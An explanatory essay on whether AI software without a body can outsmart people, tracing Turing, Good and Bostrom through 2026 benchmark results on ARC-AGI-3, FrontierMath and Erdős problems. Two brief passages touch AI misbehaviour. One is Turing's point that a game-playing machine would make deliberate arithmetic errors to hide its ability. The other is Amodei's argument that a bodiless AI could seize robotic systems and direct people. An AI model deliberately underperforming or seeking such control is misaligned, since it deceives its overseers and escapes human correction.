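# Will AI Software Outsmart Humans? Machine Intelligence Considered Apart from Robot Bodies

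## What it means for software to outsmart people, with no body required

AI software is an artificial intelligence system that has no body and acts only through a computer. It takes in and produces text, images and code, sometimes with access to a network. Researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about whether and when such software will surpass people in intellectual ability. Public debate often confuses this with the separate question of whether engineers can build a robot with humanlike hands and legs. A program that proves theorems better than any mathematician has surpassed mathematicians at mathematics, whether or not any machine can do physical tasks such as folding laundry.

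Embodiment means having a physical body with sensors and moving parts for perceiving and acting. A cognitive task is one whose result, such as a translation, a tax return or a piece of software, a worker can deliver through a computer without handling objects.

### Turing's typed conversation

The British mathematician Alan Turing separated intellect from body in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to deserve discussion, so he replaced it with a parlour game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

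The typing matters most here because it removes voices, faces and hands from the contest. In Turing's words, it draws "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for losing a beauty contest or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Players may boast about their strength, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration. The questions can still cover many subjects, and Turing's examples include requests for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move.

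Turing took the same view of learning. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. This pupil would have no legs and might have no eyes, but Turing didn't think this mattered much. He cited Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, whose education worked because she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. Her example is good evidence that a learner doesn't need the full set of senses, but weaker evidence that thought doesn't need a body at all, since Keller had hands and her teacher spelled words into them. Turing suggested either starting with something abstract like chess or buying a machine the best sense organs available and teaching it English, and he wanted people to try both.

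Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. A machine that does this well can pass for a person in a short conversation, but that doesn't show it is cleverer than one. Failing the test would also prove little, because a machine might think well in a way quite unlike ours. Turing noted that a man pretending to be a machine would similarly give himself away at once by his slow, inaccurate arithmetic. Finding out whether software exceeds people requires a contest with scores.

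### Chess and Go

Board games have clear results, so they can show when software has outplayed a person. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, who held eighteen international Go titles. Both programs were credited with their wins even though people moved the pieces for them. An IBM engineer made Deep Blue's moves, and Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer, placed AlphaGo's stones.

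So people already accept, at least for games, that whatever chose the moves gets credit for the win. We can learn much less from the matches about intelligence in general. As the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) observed, computers have long outperformed us in narrow domains "from arithmetic to chess", but Deep Blue could not have answered a question about the weather.

### Exceeding a person and outwitting one

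Software can outsmart people in two senses: it can exceed them in ability, or it can outwit a particular person in a contest, by a trap, a bluff or a lie. The winner of a chess match does both, but one can happen without the other. A pocket calculator is better than everyone at multiplication but has never outwitted anyone, and a card sharp can outwit a physics professor without knowing any physics.

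Both meanings appear in Turing's paper. He hoped that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", which concerns ability, but his game rewards deception. In one sample exchange, the questioner asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after thirty seconds, gets the answer 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes to hide that it was better at arithmetic than its human rival, because perfect answers would give it away.

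The two senses of "outsmart" require different evidence. Researchers test for superior ability by giving software and people the same work under comparable conditions and comparing the results. Outwitting can only be shown against an opponent who is trying not to lose, and the outcome depends heavily on who that opponent is and what they expect. Forecasts of when AI will overtake people are nearly always about ability.

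### Language models, agents and benchmarks

Deep Blue only played chess. The current argument is about language models, which are much more general. A language model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it an enormous quantity of text, have it guess each next fragment, and adjust the numbers to improve its guesses. Further training favours answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. No programmer writes the rules of tax law or French grammar into the model, and its developers only partly understand how it arrives at an answer. Turing expected this, writing that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

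On its own, a language model returns a reply and stops. To make an AI agent, developers place the model inside another program, the harness, which runs it in a loop. The harness supplies a goal and a set of permitted actions, such as opening a file, running code or searching the web. The model's output names an action, the harness carries it out and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out. Because the harness also controls what information the model receives at each step, the same model can score quite differently in different harnesses.

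A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different systems, and people, can be compared on the same test. Benchmarks become less useful over time because questions leak into the text that developers use to train their models, and because the test no longer separates strong systems once they all score near the top. A claim that software "beats humans" on a benchmark also depends on which humans took it, how long they had and how hard they tried.

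### How much better, and than whom

That last difficulty also arises outside benchmarks. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets. When people talk about software outsmarting humanity, they usually mean one of four levels, each harder to reach than the one before.

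The easiest way for software to outsmart people is to be better at one task. Software did this decades ago, but that does little to settle whether it will outsmart people more generally. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, an explainer for newcomers, uses chess as its example of a narrow skill that falls short of superintelligence.

Equaling an educated adult across the whole range of cognitive tasks is much harder. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, although some definitions also include physical work and others use a different standard. Aguilera Briones describes a proposal by thirty-three researchers who took a list of abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence and tested AI systems against it. They found a "jagged" profile, in which the systems were strong on tasks that draw on dense knowledge but critically weak in basic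 functions such as storing long-term memories. The results are for systems from 2024 and 2025, but the unevenness explains why people disagree about whether software has reached this level. If a system beats an educated adult on nine abilities and fails badly on the tenth, people who judge by the average will say it has reached the level, while those who require all ten will say it hasn't.

Aguilera Briones tested this on a real claim, that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on a psychological profile, the efficiency of learning new skills or a graded scale of capabilities. Under an economic definition, it could not be judged without evidence that software was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and asks for independent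 checks, so the exact pattern deserves some caution. Still, it is hard to dispute that the answer changed with the definition when the systems and evidence were the same.

A higher standard than matching an educated adult is outperforming the best experts in every field, which is roughly what people mean by superintelligence. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (as reproduced on organism.earth). Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence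 explosion". This process doesn't require a body, but it does require each generation to improve the next by enough to keep it going, and Good offered no measurement of that.

Good also predicted when such a machine would arrive, and he was wrong. His 1965 paper called an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had guessed 1978. His definition still holds even though his forecasts failed, but anyone predicting a year now might consider those failures.

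In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written in the 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts wisdom, social ability and creativity in science among those fields, and he deliberately doesn't specify what the intellect is made of. In his later book *Superintelligence*, as AISafety.info quotes it, the intellect "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Unlike Good, Bostrom leaves room for occasional exceptions, which is sensible because even a perfect player can't beat a competent human at noughts and crosses. Wilks, who quotes another version, points out that Bostrom himself concedes the definition is vague, and criticises him for calling AI dangerous without studying its methods in detail.

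In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. "Most" is a lower bar than Good's "all", but Amodei is far more specific about equipment. The system can use every channel open to a remote worker, including video, mouse and keyboard, and can work alone on a job that takes weeks. It has no physical embodiment, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory design new ones for itself. Amodei takes "intelligence" to mean general problem-solving ability, and he grants that researchers dispute whether any such single thing exists. He also sells AI, and Aguilera Briones thinks such a commercial interest doesn't make a definition false but does count against using it as a public standard.

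The hardest level is to outperform all of humanity working together. A Fourmilab review of Bostrom's book describes systems that first become more intelligent than any human who has ever lived and then advance to "superiority over all human society taken as a whole". No single person could build an airliner, which takes thousands of specialists, written records and a great deal of checking. Software could therefore outperform every individual expert and still fall short of what they can do together.

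The obvious way for software to match a large group of people is to run many copies of it. Amodei supposes that a developer could run millions of instances of the same model, each at ten to a hundred times human speed, and he calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Good similarly suggested in 1962 that linked machines could act as one, while human committees are limited to speech. Neither writer shows that a million copies of one mind would divide up work as well as a million different people do, and copies that share a blind spot may all make the same mistake.

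### Software, its helpers and robots

Software alone produces information, such as a proof, a forecast or a block of code. It can also act through people and connected machines, such as the laboratory equipment Amodei mentions, by sending them instructions to carry out. This is a middle ground between a program on a server and a robot, where the software has to see, balance and grip for itself.

Deep Blue, which had a person move its pieces, was a small example of software acting through people. Amodei's larger example is a virtual biologist that invents methods and designs experiments, then has lab robots or people run them, much as the head of a laboratory relies on graduate students. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he responds to the objection that an AI without a body could never gain control of much. He argues that such an AI could take over existing robotic systems,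 such as self-driving cars, and speed up the building of more, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of someone they have never met. The point about people seems stronger, though it assumes that they would follow the AI's instructions.

Even with helpers, software would face physical delays. Amodei writes that cells and animals grow at a fixed speed and that many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Software might reason better than every living biologist and still need years to develop a cancer treatment, so the effects would reach hospitals some time after software surpassed people in thought.

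The distinction between connected machines and robots is also unclear. Good imagined cheap robots whose "brains" would be in the main machines and stay in constant contact with their "bodies". In that design, most of the intelligence is ordinary software that operates the robot from a distance.

RoboCup, a robot football competition first proposed in 1997, deliberately runs some leagues with physical robots and others purely in simulation, with the shared aim of beating the human World Cup champions by 2050. In *Is humanity just a phase in a robotic evolution?*, Prokopenko and Budden reported in 2015 that physical robots seldom used the clever team behaviour developed in the simulation leagues, partly because robots are expensive to buy, maintain and transport. They argued more broadly that software inside a network can improve much faster than a robot, because a robot's motors and sensors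 have to improve too. One competition is weak evidence for such a general claim, and robotics has advanced since 2015. But the argument fits with Moravec's paradox, the observation that engineers find a toddler's skills of seeing and moving harder to reproduce than an adult's skill at chess.

### What a body does to a forecast

Including physical tasks in the question can change a forecaster's answer by years, even if her beliefs stay the same. Suppose she expects software to surpass the best experts at every cognitive task in 2032, and robots to match skilled workers at every physical task in 2045. She would answer 2032 if asked when AI will outdo people at all cognitive tasks, but 2045 if asked about all tasks, because she expects the physical ones to take longer.

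The chance that AI can do all cognitive and all physical work by a given year cannot be higher than the chance that it can do the cognitive work alone. So if a forecaster is consistent, adding physical work to the definition either delays the year by which she gives AI a 50 per cent chance or leaves it unchanged. A headline date in the 2040s for "human-level AI" may therefore reflect doubts about physical work as much as doubts about reasoning. The best-known survey of AI researchers asks about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and Aguilera Briones gives its median answer as 2047.

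The calculation assumes that machine thinking can advance faster than robotics. Some researchers hold that a system without a body will never reach full human understanding. If they are right, the forecaster's date of 2032 is too early, and better robots would have to come first.

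## Testing cognitive ability without the body: a human test battery and ARC-AGI-3

Psychologists have tested human intelligence for over a century, and their methods offer one way to check whether software has reached the level of an educated adult. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures this with a score out of 100, using tasks modelled on the ones psychologists set for people. This is the thirty-three-author proposal that Aguilera Briones described, with its "jagged" results for current AI.

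### Ten abilities from human psychology

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating digits also tend to be good at following a string of spoken instructions, whatever their vocabulary, psychologists infer that both tasks draw on one underlying ability. Decades of this work produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, a small number of broad abilities beneath it, and many narrow ones, such as associative memory, at the bottom.

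The theory separates fluid from crystallized intelligence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes fluid intelligence as reasoning in new situations with little help from acquired knowledge, and crystallized intelligence as the knowledge and skills gained through learning and experience. A language model that has processed much of the internet could have a lot of crystallized intelligence but very little fluid intelligence.

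Hendrycks and colleagues test ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. They leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". They include sight and hearing, so a system that handles only text can't get full marks. A few tasks still resemble physical skills. One measures how quickly the system moves a mouse pointer. In another, the system sees a picture of an open suitcase and has to identify the path the zipper should follow to close it. This requires understanding how the zipper moves, but not physically moving it.

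The table gives the scores for two language models from the company OpenAI, each out of 10.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
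| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a short story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to a rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; compare two rhythms | 0 | 6 |
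| Speed | Copy out a passage; react to a colour | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed contributed nothing.

To test memory storage, an examiner gives the system something new, such as a 3,000-word story, a limerick or a set of faces with names. After the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, the examiner starts a new session, turns off web search and asks about the material. Both models scored zero. A language model's adjustable numbers normally stop changing when training ends, so nothing carries over from one session to the next unless a program outside the model saves it.

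Some of the other low scores partly reflect strict pass marks. To earn the four points for not inventing facts, a model must have an error rate below 5 per cent on a set of factual questions, without web search. A model that cut its error rate from 40 per cent to 10 per cent would still fail.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored no model newer than GPT-5, so their profile describes the AI of 2025. They specify the tasks in enough detail that others can grade later models by hand, although two graders may disagree on some answers.

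### How an average hides a missing ability

Because the total is a sum, high scores on some abilities can hide the absence of another. Suppose one system scores 10 on nine abilities and 0 on memory storage, and another scores 9 on all ten. Both get 90 per cent, but the first couldn't learn a client's preferences on Monday and apply them on Thursday. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar example, compare the lack of memory storage to amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

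The paper also accepts that other weights would be reasonable, but changing them doesn't help much. If memory storage counted for 20 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to about 51 per cent. If memory storage counted for nothing, the total would rise to about 63. All three figures make GPT-5 look a little over halfway to an educated adult, when it was already past most adults in mathematics and had no lasting memory. The paper compares a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. An engine with no fuel pump doesn't run at 90 per cent power, so on that view the scores shouldn't be added up.

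Developers can work around a missing ability, which makes it harder to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a developer might make up for a model's inability to store anything by loading an entire archive of past work into its working memory each time. The authors consider this expensive and expect it to fail on jobs that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They also criticize using web search to make up for unreliable recall.

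### Games without instructions

GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, a part of the reasoning test worth one point out of 100. The test is a card-sorting task in which the player must guess the sorting rule and hears only "right" or "wrong". The rule then changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this is related to ARC-AGI-3, a much larger test of how well a system learns something unfamiliar.

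The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, a system gets no credit for what it already knows.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, including conventions such as green for "go", and relied only on basic ideas that people share, for example that objects persist and can collide. The games wait for the player to move, so quick reflexes are no advantage. Turing similarly kept physical skill out of his contest by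 having the questions typed.

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the player's number of moves with a human baseline:

level score = (human moves ÷ player's moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves and a system takes 20, the ratio is one half, which is squared to give a score of 25 per cent for that level. Squaring further lowers the score of a system that stumbles on the answer by trying everything. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth one fifteenth of the marks and the last is worth a third. The designers adapted the formula from a robot navigation measure that gives higher scores for reaching the destination by a shorter path. Time spent thinking between moves does not affect the score.

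ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it, so it excludes anyone who got stuck. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in making the human score look modest, but we should expect a figure well below 100 when the baseline is set this way.

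### From 0.50 to 99.9 per cent

AI systems scored close to zero when ARC-AGI-3 was released. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it doesn't publish but has to send through the companies' servers. The best score was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A player would score about the same by completing the first level of four games at the human baseline and no other levels.

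Six months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the same set with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize reports both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

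OpenAI had argued for this kind of setup in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had already examined those two models' failures by comparing their recorded reasoning with a written strategy for each game. OpenAI staff reviewed Sol's attempts and concluded that the harness was causing much of the confusion. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

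ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since decided to publish results both with and without such settings, and to label which is which.

The labels matter because some coverage mixed up the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent. Those figures come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large increase.

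TNW also notes that when ARC Prize varied how much Astra reasoned before each answer, raising the setting from "low" to "max" in the Standard harness increased the score from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. In the Provider Adapter, which keeps the earlier work, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning set to "none", so keeping that work helped more than raising the reasoning setting did.

But TNW's headline overstates the case. According to ARC Prize, the adapter returns the model's own earlier reasoning and gives no hints about the games, so the model must already have been able to discover the rules. A chess player who forgot her plan after every move would play badly even though she still understood chess. Astra is less good at choosing which parts of its reasoning to write down for later, which the Standard harness requires at every step.

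ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. That is reasonable, but the human testers kept their memories between moves and had no notepad. The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing one company's model with another's. The 99.9 per cent figure seems closer to a fair comparison of how well software and people can learn these games, although outsiders can't inspect the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves. The adapter also doesn't fix the gap in the test battery, because remembering the start of a game is much easier than remembering a game from last week.

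A harness can also contain a human designer's solution. The foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that when researchers built harnesses around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where entrants report their own results, an agent called Tycho is listed at 100 per cent on the public games. Such scores are weak evidence of the model's ability, because they partly reflect the intelligence of whoever built the harness.

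In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

However, the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers around $13 for each game they tried, plus a small bonus for finishing.

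### Objections to the tests

The jump from March to September raises the suspicion that AI companies trained their models on similar games. The ARC Prize team believes something similar happened with the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, which used still puzzles instead of games. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as colour 3 and magenta as colour 6. The test numbers its colours that way, but the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the name of the test. A company can give a model this kind of familiarity without having the test's answers. It can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over.

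ARC Prize responded by publishing only 25 of the 135 games and making the hidden ones harder and deliberately different. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so an examiner can reword a question or write a new one. Both precautions work well against memorised answers but less well against practice on similar tasks, because an outside tester who can only reach a model through a company's servers cannot directly see what it was trained on.

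Two explanations for Astra's success remain. It may be much better at learning in general, or it may have had a lot of practice at this type of game. The difference matters because in April the ARC Prize team argued that reasoning models were still limited to subjects where they had broad knowledge and exact feedback on their answers, and that this was a key reason they fell short of AGI. If Astra learned the hidden games from scratch, that argument is now much weaker. Testing Astra on unfamiliar tasks that look nothing like a grid game would help show which explanation is right.

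Another objection is that a test designed for people may measure something different in a machine. People who are good at pattern puzzles usually do well on other mental tests too, so psychologists can learn a lot from an hour of testing. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that this need not hold for AI. They say they weighted every ability equally because they don't know which ones matter most in a machine, and they treat pattern puzzles as a measure of abstract reasoning only. That is a fair defense of the weights, but the ten categories still come from the way human scores cluster, and the abilities of software may cluster quite differently.

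ARC-AGI-3 avoids some of this difficulty by counting moves for people and machines alike. People see the grid as coloured pictures, while the models receive it as text. The ARC Prize team doubts that this held the models back, because the harness that took Opus 4.6 to 97.1 per cent used the same format. Scores on the games still can't be compared with scores on the battery. Aguilera Briones argues that these definitions of AGI measure different quantities, so GPT-5's 57 per cent and Astra's 62.7 per cent don't show that AI improved by six points.

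Neither test gives a system much chance to show initiative or judgement, such as noticing a problem that nobody has mentioned or deciding that a task isn't worth doing. In the battery, an examiner poses every question, and planning is worth only one point out of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they set out to measure core mental abilities, and that their score doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate. They add that the battery covers some social understanding, such as recognising emotions in faces.

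ARC-AGI-3 requires more initiative because the player has to discover the goal. But there is always a goal to find, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize acknowledges that real life is more complicated and open-ended. Its president, Greg Kamradt, calls Astra a "meaningful step change" in a comment on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

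## Software against human experts: mathematics, persuasion and forecasting

Research mathematics is a good test of whether AI software can innovate because it needs no body. The finished product is text, and other people can check whether it is right. If software proves something that the best mathematicians couldn't, people can judge its ability by the proof rather than by how clever it seems.

### FrontierMath: research problems with known answers

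The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems written by mathematicians. In July 2025 it launched Tier 4, the hardest level. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. Each has a definite answer, typically a number or formula, which its author has worked out. The model can run code and, because the scored problems aren't public, can also search the web in some tests. It gets the mark only if its final answer matches the author's.

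Grading only the final answer is easy and objective, but it ignores the reasoning. A model can get full marks by spotting a pattern and guessing that it continues, whereas a mathematician writing a paper would have to prove that it does.

The best score at launch was about 5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 scored problems, or 13 per cent, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI rounds to 98.

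The last two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. If an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly loses the mark. If the keys to two in five of the old Tier 4 problems were wrong, nobody could have scored much above 60 per cent, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 would have been nearly two-thirds of the marks available. The share of wrong keys in Tier 4 may have been much lower, but the correction probably accounts for some of the jump to 97.6. It can't account for the rise from 5 to 38, because both of those scores came from the old set.

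OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had 28 of the 48 scored Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 Pro on the problems it held, the model should have done better on those. It did worse, solving 25 per cent of them and 55 per cent of the ones Epoch withheld. With so few problems the difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that OpenAI cheated with that model.

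I doubt any one mathematician could match Astra's score, because the problems cover most major branches of mathematics and specialists seldom work in more than a few. But each problem's author could already solve it. To find out whether software can go beyond what mathematicians collectively know, we need to test it on problems that nobody has solved.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

An unsolved problem has no answer key, so someone has to check the proof. Mathematicians increasingly do this with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. They write the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that they can build on nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

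Translating a proof into this kind of code used to be very slow. Hales says that formalising a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement in the code follows from Lean's axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. For a long argument, this is a stronger guarantee than a human referee can give. But it applies only to the statement in the code, which may differ from the theorem the author describes in English.

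Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, shows how easily this can happen. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. If an author forgets to exclude zero, the statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, because no proof of the false statement will pass Lean's check. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is worse, because a proof can then pass without settling the real question. Finding such a mistake may take a lot of reading. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

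An author could also hide the conclusion among the proof's assumptions, so the guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* allow only Lean's standard axioms. Lean itself has had at least one bug that affected its logical soundness. The usual defence is to check the proof with several kernels written in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

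Even a perfect check can't establish who had the idea, whether the result is new or whether anybody understands it, all of which matter when comparing software with experts.

### Open problems from Erdős's list

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful but was not the same as solving the problems. OpenAI's staff withdrew the claim.

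Bloom later helped build a proper test. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 difficult and mathematically interesting problems from the 652 still open on the site. Bloom required that a human's solution to each problem would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for five models. Each model could try a problem only once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. The models had no internet access, but they could use mathematical software and an offline collection of papers. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, for $218 in 15 hours, and proved another for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

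Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which brought the number of problems it had solved to five. It solved two of the five on every attempt, one six times out of six and the other four out of four. Most of the problems it never solved had two to five attempts each. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but the whole effort cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per problem solved, because nearly all the money went on failed attempts.

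The score of 3 per cent is far below the 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, but mathematicians had solved none of these 68 problems, and $300 wouldn't pay one for many hours. The Lean requirement also makes the test harder than ordinary research. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, its written proof filled 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib lacked. A model could have a correct idea and still use up its budget while writing the proof in Lean.

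By October 29, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from some source, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI released many of them together that month, having produced them with a model more capable than any Epoch had tested.

### OpenAI's fluid proof and its 722 manuscripts

OpenAI first used its unreleased model on a much more famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the speed of a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution.

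On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force. A vortex forms that shrinks and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, a breakdown with such a force counts as a solution to the prize problem. The proof doesn't settle whether a breakdown can happen without an outside force.

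A group of about 10,000 AI agents reached the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started work. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

OpenAI's staff helped the agents by choosing the problem and giving different versions of it to different groups. When one group solved a related question about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents over from other problems and showed them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and share them among the groups. This is roughly what a research director does. OpenAI doesn't describe any person supplying a step of the proof.

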